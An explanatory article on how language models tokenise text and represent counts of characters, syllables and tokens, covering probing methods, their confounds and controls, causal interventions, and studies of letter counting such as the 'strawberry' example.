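# How language models represent and count syllables, characters and tokens

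## What a language model sees, and what there is to count

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the end and runs the model again. ChatGPT and Claude both work like this. The pieces are tokens rather than letters or sounds. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single symbol, and the model receives each one as an integer.

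Those integers don't show that "seven" has five letters or two syllables. Models can still break lines of text at the right width, write verse that roughly scans, and spell, although they have made well-known mistakes when asked to count the letters in a word. These abilities seem to require counts of some kind, and researchers have looked for such counts inside the models.

### How text becomes tokens

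A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, and developers build it before they train the model. A common method is byte pair encoding, which began as a data compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation, where systems had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and often encountered words outside them.

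The algorithm starts with every word spelled out in single characters, plus a marker for the end of the word. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever that pair occurs, and repeats. The developer chooses only the number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues give a sample program with a four-word dictionary in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, so it merges first. Then "es" joins with "t", and "est" with the end marker. The next merges produce "lo" and then "low". After ten merges, "newest" and "low" are each a single symbol, while the rarer "widest" is still split into "wi", "d" and "est". The algorithm has no access to pronunciation or grammar, and it produces real suffixes like "-est" because they are frequent.

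The word "strawberry" is a larger example. According to 16x Engineer's *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry*, the GPT-4 tokeniser splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry", with the integers 496, 675 and 15717. The web tutorial *Tokenization* gives the same split. The first token contains one "r" and the last contains two, but the letters in "berry" can't be worked out from the number 15717 alone. The second cut falls between syllables, but the first goes through the middle of "straw", a mismatch that matters later for syllable counting.

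The same word does not always get the same tokens. According to the tutorial, GPT-4's tokeniser splits "unbelievable" into "un", "belie" and "vable" when it stands alone, but treats it as one token when it follows a space, as in any ordinary sentence. Tokenisers also differ from each other, so a token count means little unless the tokeniser is named. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long is a Piece of String?*, found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens, depending on the model. In languages with other scripts, a token can be smaller than a character. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows a nine-character Japanese birthday greeting that takes fourteen tokens in GPT-3's encoding and eight in GPT-4o's. Token counts can also change between versions of the same model family. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran one document through two successive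 versions of Claude and got 5,039 tokens with Opus 4.6 and 7,335 with Opus 4.7.

The integers are only labels, so token 675 is not "more" than token 496. The model uses each integer to look up a row in a table of vectors. That row is the token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training has adjusted. Anything the model has learned about a token in isolation, including its spelling, has to start from that row.

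### Inside one forward pass

Essentially all large language models today are transformers, which keep one vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, usually together with some information about position, and passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, in which what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

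Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. At position *i*, a head gives a weight *α<sub>ij</sub>* to every position *j* up to and including *i*. It then forms the weighted sum

Σ<sub>j</sub> *α<sub>ij</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*

where *v<sub>j</sub>* is a vector that the head computes from the residual stream at *j*. A linear transformation of this sum goes into the residual stream at *i*. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector at *i* with a "key" vector at each *j*, and a function named softmax makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends and what it copies from there are separable, with different matrices behind them. A head might attend to the last line break, say, and copy from it the length of the previous line.

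The second part of the layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it predicts one next token.

Attention takes averages, which makes it an awkward instrument for counting. If a head spreads its weight equally over *n* identical tokens, the result is the same vector whether *n* is 3 or 300. The count survives only if the average includes something else to measure against. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, work this out for a stripped-down model with a single attention layer that has to count the spaces in a string. The string ends in a boundary symbol, and *γ* is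 the attention weight on that symbol relative to one space. For a string of nothing but spaces, the share of attention that falls on the spaces is then

*n* / (*n* + *γ*)

When *γ* = 10, going from one space to two raises the share from 0.091 to 0.167, but going from 50 to 51 raises it only from 0.833 to 0.836. The gaps between neighbouring counts shrink as the count grows, and a read-out has to turn them back into steps of one. Shaffy and colleagues prove that a linear read-out can never be exact in this model. With rounding, it can be correct for all lengths up to any maximum fixed in advance, provided the model's weights may grow with that maximum. The proof doesn't limit real models, which have many heads and layers plus MLPs, but it gives a reason to expect large counts to become hard to tell apart before small ones do.

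A model could instead keep a running tally, where each token adds one to the previous token's count. But the model processes all positions in a layer at the same time, so the computation at one token cannot use a count that is still being computed at the previous token in that layer. Each step of the tally therefore takes another layer, and a model with 96 layers would soon run out. Shaffy and colleagues add that this limit applies only to a literal tally and does not rule out other ways of counting.

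Complexity theory supports the same conclusion. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can take majority votes. Counting the marks in a string is in that class, so a single pass can count them in principle, but it has to do so in parallel.

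### What writing out the steps changes

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, every token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) describe each such token as "a kind of recurrent state", which can store an intermediate result for later use. In theory, these written steps greatly increase what a transformer can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that an idealised transformer with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems and found that they needed the written steps for the three inherently serial ones.

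Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid records in long passages and asked language models how many there were. In twelve comparisons, they tested both direct answers and written reasoning. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the counts and passage lengths up to 20,000 tokens. When Qwen3-8B, an open model, answered directly, some of its attention heads spread their attention over many records at once, but when it reasoned in writing, heads attended mainly to the next record on the list. Written reasoning can still fail, because an error at any step makes the count wrong. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, a list of twenty comes out right only about 82% of the time.

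To count in a single pass, a model must gather everything at once and hold the total in its vectors. Writing out "1, 2, 3" avoids this but adds text, and a model halfway through a paragraph cannot write a running character count after each word. If it needs the count, it must compute it internally at every token, in the same pass that selects the next one.

### One line in every unit

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines. One of their sample texts is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, with line breaks at a maximum width of 40 characters. The first line is:

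> Four score and seven years ago our

It has 7 words and 34 characters (28 letters and 6 spaces). It has 9 syllables if "four" and "our" have one each, but many speakers give "our" two, and some accents give "four" two as well, so 10 and 11 are also defensible.

GPT-2's tokeniser splits the line into 7 tokens. The first is "Four", and each of the other six is a space followed by a word. The line could not have fewer tokens, because the tokeniser first cuts text into runs of letters with at most one space in front, as annotated code on DagsHub shows, and no token can span two runs. It has no more than 7 because every word in it is common enough to have its own token. Roberts and colleagues found that words drawn at random from an English dictionary database need more than two tokens each on average. The usual rules of thumb overestimate the count for this line, with four characters per token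 giving 8.5 tokens and 0.75 words per token giving 9.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku may well need a different number again, because its vocabulary includes a zero-width token that only marks the next token for a capital letter.

Of these totals, only the token count is a count of things the model receives. To count characters, a model needs to have learned something about the spelling behind each integer. Syllables are further removed from the input because they depend on sound, which the input doesn't contain. A text-only model can learn about them only indirectly, presumably from sources such as rhymes, verse and dictionaries, and some words, such as "our", have more than one correct syllable count.

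### Stored, running and remaining counts

The table below goes through the line token by token, with the width limit of 40 characters and the nine-syllable reading.

| Token | Characters in token | Characters so far | Characters left of 40 | Syllables in word | Syllables so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | 4 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| (space)score | 6 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| (space)and | 4 | 14 | 26 | 1 | 3 |
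| (space)seven | 6 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| (space)years | 6 | 26 | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| (space)ago | 4 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| (space)our | 4 | 34 | 6 | 1 | 9 |

The number of characters in a token and the number of syllables in a word are stored counts, meaning that a model can memorise them because they are the same in every text, apart from quirks of pronunciation. The model's vocabulary is finite, and training gives it many chances to learn each entry. There is good evidence that embeddings hold this sort of information. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained probes, which are small models that predict a property from a language model's internal vectors, to tell whether a given letter occurs in a token. The probes scored 93.7 out of 100 on the embeddings of the model GPT-J, against 48.4 on random vectors. They tested whether a letter was present, not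 how many times it occurred, but both kinds of information have the same source. Words of several tokens are harder because no single embedding has to contain the count for the whole word. A model that has not memorised that "strawberry" has three r's must add up the r's in its tokens.

The totals so far are running counts, which the model cannot get from memory alone. The token for "our" comes after 30 characters here and after some other number elsewhere. Attention heads have to collect the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break and combine them at the current position, which raises the averaging problem. The model also has to restart the count at each new line. Because the running count is a sum of stored counts, it includes any errors in them.

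A remaining count is a limit, or an expected end, minus the running count. After "our", 6 characters remain. The next word, "fathers", needs 8 with its space, so the line has to break. To work this out, a model needs both quantities at the same position, and something in the network has to compare them. Claude 3.5 Haiku is not told that the width is 40 and can't yet infer it on the first line of a text. It has to infer the width from earlier lines, and Gurnee and colleagues found that by the third line it placed line breaks correctly with high probability. They found all three kinds of count in the model: the lengths of single tokens, the characters in the current line and the characters left. In other cases, such as the number of tokens still to come in an answer, the text contains no limit, and the model can only compare its progress with an estimate of where the answer will end.

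## How probes are built and what they can prove

To look for a count inside a language model, researchers usually start with a probe. They run the model on texts whose counts they know and save one vector from the residual stream for each text. Then they fit the probe to predict the count from the vector, leaving the language model unchanged. If the probe predicts accurately on new texts, the count is decodable, which means the vector contains enough information to work it out. Finding out whether the language model uses that information takes other experiments.

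### Where to look

A model with 32 layers that reads a ten-token prompt produces 320 vectors, not counting the embeddings. Most studies fit a separate probe at each layer and compare the scores, which can differ a lot. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, fitted probes to 25 language models and found that a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") was easiest to read in the first layers. In Turkish, the accuracy of linear probes on this task fell from 0.95 in early layers to 0.25 in late ones. Grammatical form, such as tense or number, stayed about equally readable throughout. The more layers a study tries, the more likely it is that one will score well by chance, so it is safer to pick the layer on one set of data and report its score on another.

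A probe's accuracy also depends on which token's vector it reads. In models that generate text, attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so a vector in the middle of a word can't reflect the rest of it. Researchers therefore usually take the last token of the word or of the whole prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) compared positions using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". In the open model Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the letters within a single token were over 90% accurate in the early layers. Probes for the whole word's count stayed above 80% at the word's last token, but were below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A probe's score within the word is therefore weak evidence of what information is available at the end of the prompt.

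### Regression or one class per count

A ridge-regression probe treats the count as a quantity. For a vector *h* it predicts

*ŷ* = *w* · *h* + *b*

and the fitting procedure chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

Σ<sub>i</sub> (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *w* · *h<sub>i</sub>* − *b*)² + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The first term is the squared error over the training examples. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, *λ*. Put the training vectors in the rows of a matrix *X* and the counts in a column *y*, and subtract the means from both so that *b* drops out. The solution is then

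*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

The penalty is needed because probes often have more weights than training examples. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained syllable probes on 1,600 words at a time, and one of their models, Llama 3.1 8B, has vectors with 4,096 entries. Without a penalty, a linear probe of that size can fit practically any labels on its training words, even random ones, which is why only scores on held-out words are informative.

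A softmax probe treats each count as a separate class. It has a weight vector *w<sub>c</sub>* for every possible count *c* and gives the probability

P(*c* | *h*) = exp(*w<sub>c</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>c</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*w<sub>k</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>k</sub>*)

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log P(correct count). Datta and colleagues used this type of probe without the *b* terms.

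A regression probe assumes that the count grows along a single straight direction, so it can fit poorly if the model arranges its counts along a curve. A probe that treats each count as a separate class doesn't need that assumption, but it needs training examples of every count and doesn't use the fact that 7 is closer to 8 than to 20. A bad score from either type is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the count, as the failed first probes in Gurnee and colleagues' line-breaking study show.

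The two types also use different scores, and R² penalizes small errors less. Suppose a probe for counts from 1 to 100 is always off by exactly three. The variance of the counts is about 833 and the mean squared error is 9, so R² is 1 − 9/833, or 0.989, even though the probe never gives the right number.

### Linear or flexible

A probe can also be a small neural network. This helps if the model stores the count in a form that no single direction captures, but the network may compute the count itself. Even if a vector only identifies the word, a large enough network trained on enough words could learn to map it to a syllable count.

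Li and Subramani fitted both linear and more flexible probes and reported the gap between them. The flexible probe had almost no advantage in predicting grammatical form, which suggests that this information is encoded linearly. It did better than the linear probe on dictionary forms, especially in the later layers.

A linear probe can also produce a count that the model never computed, because the probe takes a weighted sum. For example, if a model represents a word as a vector with one entry for each letter position, set to 1 if the letter is an "r" and 0 otherwise, a linear probe with a weight of 1 on every entry would output the number of r's.

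### Keeping test words out of training

If the same word appears in both training and test data, the probe can score well by recognising the word. Datta and colleagues split their data 70/15/15 into training, development and test sets so that no word (or, in the probes for single tokens, no token) appears in more than one set.

This rules out memorised words, but in the whole-word probes it doesn't rule out memorised pieces. If a tokeniser splits off "-ness", the piece can end one word in the training set and another in the test set, and a probe can then count two of the s's just by recognising the piece. A stricter split would also keep the last token of every test word out of the training set.

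### The length confound

Long words tend to have more syllables, so a probe that detects only the length of a word will appear to detect its syllable count. For the first five words in this table, the best-fitting straight line for predicting syllables from letters is syllables = 0.42 × letters − 0.09.

| Word | Letters | Syllables | Predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
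| table | 5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| music | 5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| banana | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| elephant | 8 | 3 | 3.3 |
| strength | 8 | 1 | 3.3 |

The squared errors for the five words add up to 0.42, and the squared differences between the syllable counts and their mean add up to 2.8. R² is therefore 1 − 0.42/2.8, or about 0.85. This calculation uses no information about how the words sound.

The word "strength" has as many letters as "elephant" but only one syllable. When it is added, the best line through all six words has an R² of about 0.12. If the old line is kept instead, R² falls to −0.43, because the line's predictions are worse than guessing the mean every time. Negative R² values are common when a probe fails on held-out data.

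Five words are too few to generalize about English, but they show why a syllable probe has to do better than a prediction from word length alone. One way to test this is to predict syllable counts from letter count, then from letter count and the model's vector together, and measure how much the vector improves predictions on held-out words. Another is to choose test words whose syllable counts don't correlate with their length. For example, "scratched" and "economics" both have nine letters, but "scratched" has one syllable and "economics" has four. If all the test words have nine letters, the probe can't use length to tell them apart.

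Liao and Shi's best syllable probe had an R² of 0.713 on a general sample of 2,000 common words. This score may well reflect knowledge of sound, but they report no letter-length baseline, so readers can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from word length.

Other correlates can play the same role. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts grammatical categories with 85% accuracy, perhaps only because the vectors identify the words and most words have a usual category. For running counts, the likely correlate is position in the text. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times a word occurs in a list that repeats it. The probes had an R² above 0.99 in most layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but they came from only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions. Each extra repetition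 also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes could have measured prompt length instead of the number of repetitions.

### Controls, and what each one rules out

The simplest control replaces the model's vectors with random numbers. Kaushal and Mahowald did this with their letter probes, and Liao and Shi did it for syllables, where R² never rose above 0.001. This control rules out a score that comes from label frequencies or a fault in the procedure. It can't rule out a score that comes from length, because random vectors contain no information about length either.

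A second control keeps the vectors and randomises the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn such tags by memorising them word by word. They subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on real tags and called the difference selectivity. On vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results were:

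| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The network scored 0.1 points higher but could memorise far more. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on real tags (97.2 to 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer.

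Later work found problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the control task by returning the training label for a word seen in training and the most common label for a new one. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is wrong for 80% of those, the table scores 96%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a randomised model, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's capacity.

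A more serious limit for counts is that a probe can be highly selective without detecting syllables. A probe that reads only word length would do well on syllable counts and badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

Random labels are also uninformative as a control when all the test words are new, because nothing can predict a random number for an unseen word. Liao and Shi ran such a test and inevitably got an R² of zero or below. Datta and colleagues skip control tasks for this reason and argue that their scores reflect what the vectors contain. They are right that memorised words can't explain the scores, but their argument doesn't address correlated properties. For example, long words tend to contain more of any given letter.

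A harder test is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, which has the same architecture and tokeniser but random weights. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the result comes from training. An untrained transformer still gives different tokens different vectors and mixes them through attention, so a probe may extract plenty of information from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fed 300 film-review sentences to a randomised BERT, an early transformer, and a simple probe predicted whether each was positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a brain scan of a dead salmon. Venkatesh used the embedding layer as a comparison and got an R² of −0.17. However, that probe was bound to fail because the last token of the prompt has the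 same embedding whatever the count is, so an untrained copy would have been a more informative comparison.

Surface baselines predict the count from measurable features of the text, such as letters, tokens, position or word frequency, without using a language model. They take little compute and are the most direct check on the length confound.

### When the probe is wrong

A probe's errors may not be the model's errors. One experiment tested this by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, transcripts of about 4,000 invented log-in sessions. Three failed attempts lock the account, and logging out resets the count. Every failure prints the same message, so the only way to tell whether the account is locked is to count the failures.

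A linear probe identified the correct state out of six 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a predictor given only the words of the transcript. The probe did much worse on an untrained copy of the model. Tests with random labels showed that the early layers' high scores came partly from memorised phrasings, so the experimenters used layer 18 even though layer 4 was more accurate.

The probe failed on the one distinction that required counting. On transcripts where the order of events mattered, its accuracy at distinguishing "two failures" from "locked" was 50.8%, about chance, yet its confidence in its wrong answers was 79% to 93%. The model may represent a definite but wrong count, which the probe reads correctly, or it may represent no count, in which case the probe's answer is a guess. The accuracy and confidence figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

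To test whether the vectors contained a wrong count or the first probe was guessing, the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their answers on the cases the first probe had got wrong. If the vectors contained a wrong count, both new probes should have found it. They agreed on only 34% of these errors. For the other pairs of states the first probe had confused, agreement was never above 62%. This suggests that the probe was guessing and that the model kept no usable count.

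The guesses did follow a pattern. Right after a failed attempt, the probe correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and 10% after five to eight, with most of the errors going to "locked". Over the same stretch, its accuracy on sessions that really were locked rose from 59% to 96%. A probe that had picked up the time since the last failure would produce this pattern. That would be the length confound again, though the experiment doesn't establish that. The split-half test is also limited here, because if both halves rely on the same surface cue, the two probes can agree even though the model holds no count.

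### From decodable to used

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how much the information a probe can decode from a model can differ from the information the model uses. They trained a transformer to count squares and rectangles in simple images until it made no mistakes. The model keeps one vector for each patch of the image, plus a summary vector that it uses to produce the answer.

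In the last layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, yet when Huang and Chang copied a patch from an image with two objects into the run for an image with one, the answer changed from 1 to 2. Probes could read the count from the summary vector from the middle layers on, but swapping that vector had an effect only in the final layers. At nearly every depth, a probe alone would have misidentified which vectors affected the answer. Probes on language models have similarly read rhymes from vectors that had no causal effect on the verse.

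So researchers have to intervene. Ablation removes something and checks what breaks. To remove a direction *u* of length 1 from a vector, for example, they compute

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

and let the model carry on from *h*′. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a version of this on a probe for truth in the model Gemma 2 9B. They broke the probe's direction down into sparse features and removed them in groups of 16. Some of these features mattered both to the probe and to the model's output, and removing them flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13% of statements. Features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time, which matters because almost any intervention changes the output if it does enough damage.

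Ablation can also miss a component that matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that behaviour can stay the same because other pathways take over, so the lack of an effect doesn't prove that the component was unused. The result also depends on what replaces the missing part. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 for a list of ten. When Venkatesh replaced the output of one late MLP with zeros, the model still answered 14, but replacing it with the MLP's average output on other lists changed the answer to 11. In the 1B model, removing the suspected MLP changed some wrong answers to other wrong answers and never produced the right one. The MLP therefore contributes to the failure, but the result doesn't show that it was hiding a correct count.

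Activation patching copies a vector from one run into another. Datta and colleagues run a clean prompt, such as one asking for the a's in "apple", and a corrupted one that asks about "ada". They copy vectors from the clean run into the corrupted one and measure how much of the clean answer comes back:

restoration = (*Δ*<sub>patched</sub> − *Δ*<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (*Δ*<sub>clean</sub> − *Δ*<sub>corrupted</sub>)

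Here *Δ* is the model's score for the clean prompt's correct count minus its average score for the two strongest wrong answers. If *Δ* is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching, restoration is 0.5. This ratio is unstable when *Δ* barely differs between the clean and corrupted runs, so the analysis includes only pairs where it differs by more than 0.5. It also excludes pairs in which the clean run doesn't favour the right answer, so the results apply only to cases where the model at least leaned towards that answer.

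The main weakness of patching is that a whole vector carries much more than a count. If the vector identifies the word "apple", later layers can count the a's from that, and the patch will succeed even if the vector held no count. Researchers can patch only the probe's direction instead, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that such narrow patches can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

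Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *αu*

Steering is useful for testing counts because we can predict how large the effect should be. If *u* encodes the number of characters in a line, raising that count by five should make the model break the line about five characters early. Adding almost any direction will change the output if *α* is large enough, so the experiment also needs to test random directions of the same size. Even a clear result shows only that the model responds to changes along *u*, not that the value along *u* matches the real count when the model reads ordinary text.

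### Questions for any counting experiment

- What else grows with the count in these texts, and how well does it predict the count without the model?
- Do the test words, or their last tokens, also occur in the training data?
- How does the same probe score on an untrained copy of the model?
- Is the score an R² or a share of exact answers, and over what range of counts?
- Does the vector come from the position where the model needs the count?
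- When the probe is wrong, would a second probe trained on other data make the same mistake?
- Did anyone change the count inside the model? If so, did the output move by the expected amount, and by more than it did after a random change of the same size?

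## Letters in a word: encoded inside, often wrong in the answer

In 2024, miscounting the r's in "strawberry" became a popular example of a chatbot error, but researchers had been studying how models learn spelling since at least 2021.

### Spelling in the embeddings

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to spell a token letter by letter from its embedding. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. The probe spelled 31.8% of the test tokens exactly from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% from GPT-2 Medium and 40.9% from AraBERT-Large, an Arabic model, but none from random vectors.

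Part of this success came from related words, since a probe trained on "dog" can more easily spell "dogs". Itzhak and Levy therefore removed each test token's 20 nearest neighbours, and every word with the same dictionary form, from the training data and repeated the test. The scores fell to 17.7%, 16.5% and 19.5%, which is still high for a test that counts a single wrong letter as failure.

Kaushal and Mahowald asked an easier question, whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate probe for each letter on equal numbers of tokens with and without it, so guessing would score about 50 out of 100. Every model they tested beat the random-vector control. Their headline score of 93.7 for GPT-J is probably too high. The paper describes it as an average over the alphabet, but Sato and Sasano (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that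 it matches only the score for "z" in the paper's chart. Kaushal and Mahowald's scores for individual letters support the correction. Four vowels scored between 83 and 86, and the easiest letters (j, w, x, q and z) scored above 93. If no other letter passed 93, the average could not exceed 93.3 even with perfect scores on those five.

Sato and Sasano's own probes for all the letters were right 88.0% of the time on GPT-J and 79.4% on GPT-2. When they controlled for length by matching the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, accuracy fell to 84.0% and 75.5%. Length explains about four points in each case, and most of the signal remains.

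### How a model learns to spell without seeing letters

Grammar is one source of spelling knowledge. About 12% of American English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognises adverbs can guess that they contain the letter. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes on grammatical features alone and got a score of 61.2, against 49.7 for a control. That score may overstate the role of grammar, because the features came from a tagger that takes GPT-J's embeddings as input and may therefore include some spelling information. Probes trained on features from an independent tagger scored only 52.3.

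Kaushal and Mahowald's other explanation is that models learn spelling because the same word can be split into different tokens. GPT's tokeniser keeps "dictionary" whole after a space, but without one it splits the word into "d" and "ictionary", and the plural into "d", "iction" and "aries". They estimate that a long word has over 200 tokenisations once its misspellings and related forms are included. A model could learn separately that these all mean the same thing, but knowing the spelling covers all of them at once. To test this, they trained simple word vectors on text with some words randomly split into other valid tokens. Splitting 5% of words this way raised the letter-probe score from 63.2 to 66.0. At 50% the score fell to 62.3, perhaps because each token then appeared too rarely in their small corpus.

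Sato and Sasano trained a small GPT-style model from scratch on altered web text. In one version, they replaced each vocabulary item with a random string, the same one every time, which preserved the grammar and meaning of sentences but broke any link between a word's meaning and its spelling. In another, they replaced every letter at random, so no real words were left. The table shows how often probes then detected letters correctly, where chance is 50%.

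| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each item always replaced by the same random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Breaking the link between meaning and spelling removed most of the signal, so much of what the model learns about letters comes from regularities such as shared stems and endings. The 58.2% is harder to explain, because that text has no linguistic regularities. Sato and Sasano trace it to the tokeniser's merge rules. If "t" and "h" merge early, for example, a token ending in "t" will rarely come before one starting with "h" in the same word. The order of tokens therefore contains some information about their letters. In another test with a simplified tokeniser, the probes scored 62.4% on random letters. The score fell to 50.1% when Sato and Sasano replaced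 the tokens with random ones of the same length, which destroys these patterns.

The evidence is mixed on whether better spelling makes a better language model. Itzhak and Levy taught a set of embeddings to spell before training RoBERTa-Large with them, and within 1,000 training steps the model performed almost the same as one that had started from random embeddings. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), however, reports consistent gains across model sizes and standard benchmarks from putting character-level structure into the embeddings. Itzhak and Levy changed only the embeddings' starting values, which later training could overwrite.

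### Knowing the letters and knowing their order

A probe can detect that "token" contains a "k" without identifying the letter's position. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes to name the letter at a particular position. They used small neural networks because a linear probe couldn't extract the letters from the embeddings. In three of the four models tested, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but accuracy dropped with each later position. Kaushal and Mahowald had found hardly any drop when probing GPT-J for letter presence, detecting 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters. The two results are compatible if embeddings record which letters a token has better than they record the order.

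The same models can still spell. Given a few examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of single tokens correctly, but Amber 6.7B spelled only 58.9%. To find where the later letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui gave the models a partly spelled token (such as "token: t o") and trained probes to read the next letter from the vector at the last position. Probe accuracy dipped in the middle layers, then rose sharply to nearly perfect. In Llama 3, the rise came a little under halfway through the layers. They conclude that later layers reconstruct the spelling. But the model's task at this position is to output the next letter, so the last layers must contain it whenever the model spells correctly. The experiment shows that models can retrieve a letter when they are about to write it, but not that the letters are available in one place when the model has to count them.

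Models' answers are similarly weak on position. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) asked seven models about strings of 4 to 10 characters and required a bare number as the answer. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time, but found the position of its first occurrence only 43.6% of the time and of its last occurrence 32.4%. Accuracy on positions was lower when the letter was in a longer token.

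The 77.3% accuracy for counting probably overstates how well the models count. Most letters in such short strings occur only once, so a model that always answers "1" would do well. Accuracy fell as the true count rose (the correlation was −0.31 on average and −0.53 for Mistral-7B), as it would if the models tended to answer "1".

### Counting in a single pass

Datta and colleagues removed this advantage by writing 10,000 prompts, such as "The number of p's in apple is", with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. They tested six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. They took the most likely next token as the answer, so each model had to answer in one forward pass, without first spelling out the word.

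The base models scored close to 33%, the rate expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, while Llama spread its answers about evenly over the three counts, regardless of the word. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%.

These habits make some of the finer results hard to interpret. The models did worse on vowels than on consonants, but vowels repeat within words more often than most consonants do, so a model that always answers "1" will be wrong about them more often even if they are no harder to count. Datta and colleagues attribute the slight lead of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which mostly answers "1", to most letters in natural words occurring only once. That can't explain a lead on a balanced test, where always answering "1" scores exactly a third.

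The probes did far better than the models' answers, with accuracy above 80% at the word's last token and somewhat lower at the end of the prompt. Datta and colleagues report that the probes could recover the correct count whether or not the model gave it, and conclude that the models encode the count but fail to use it.

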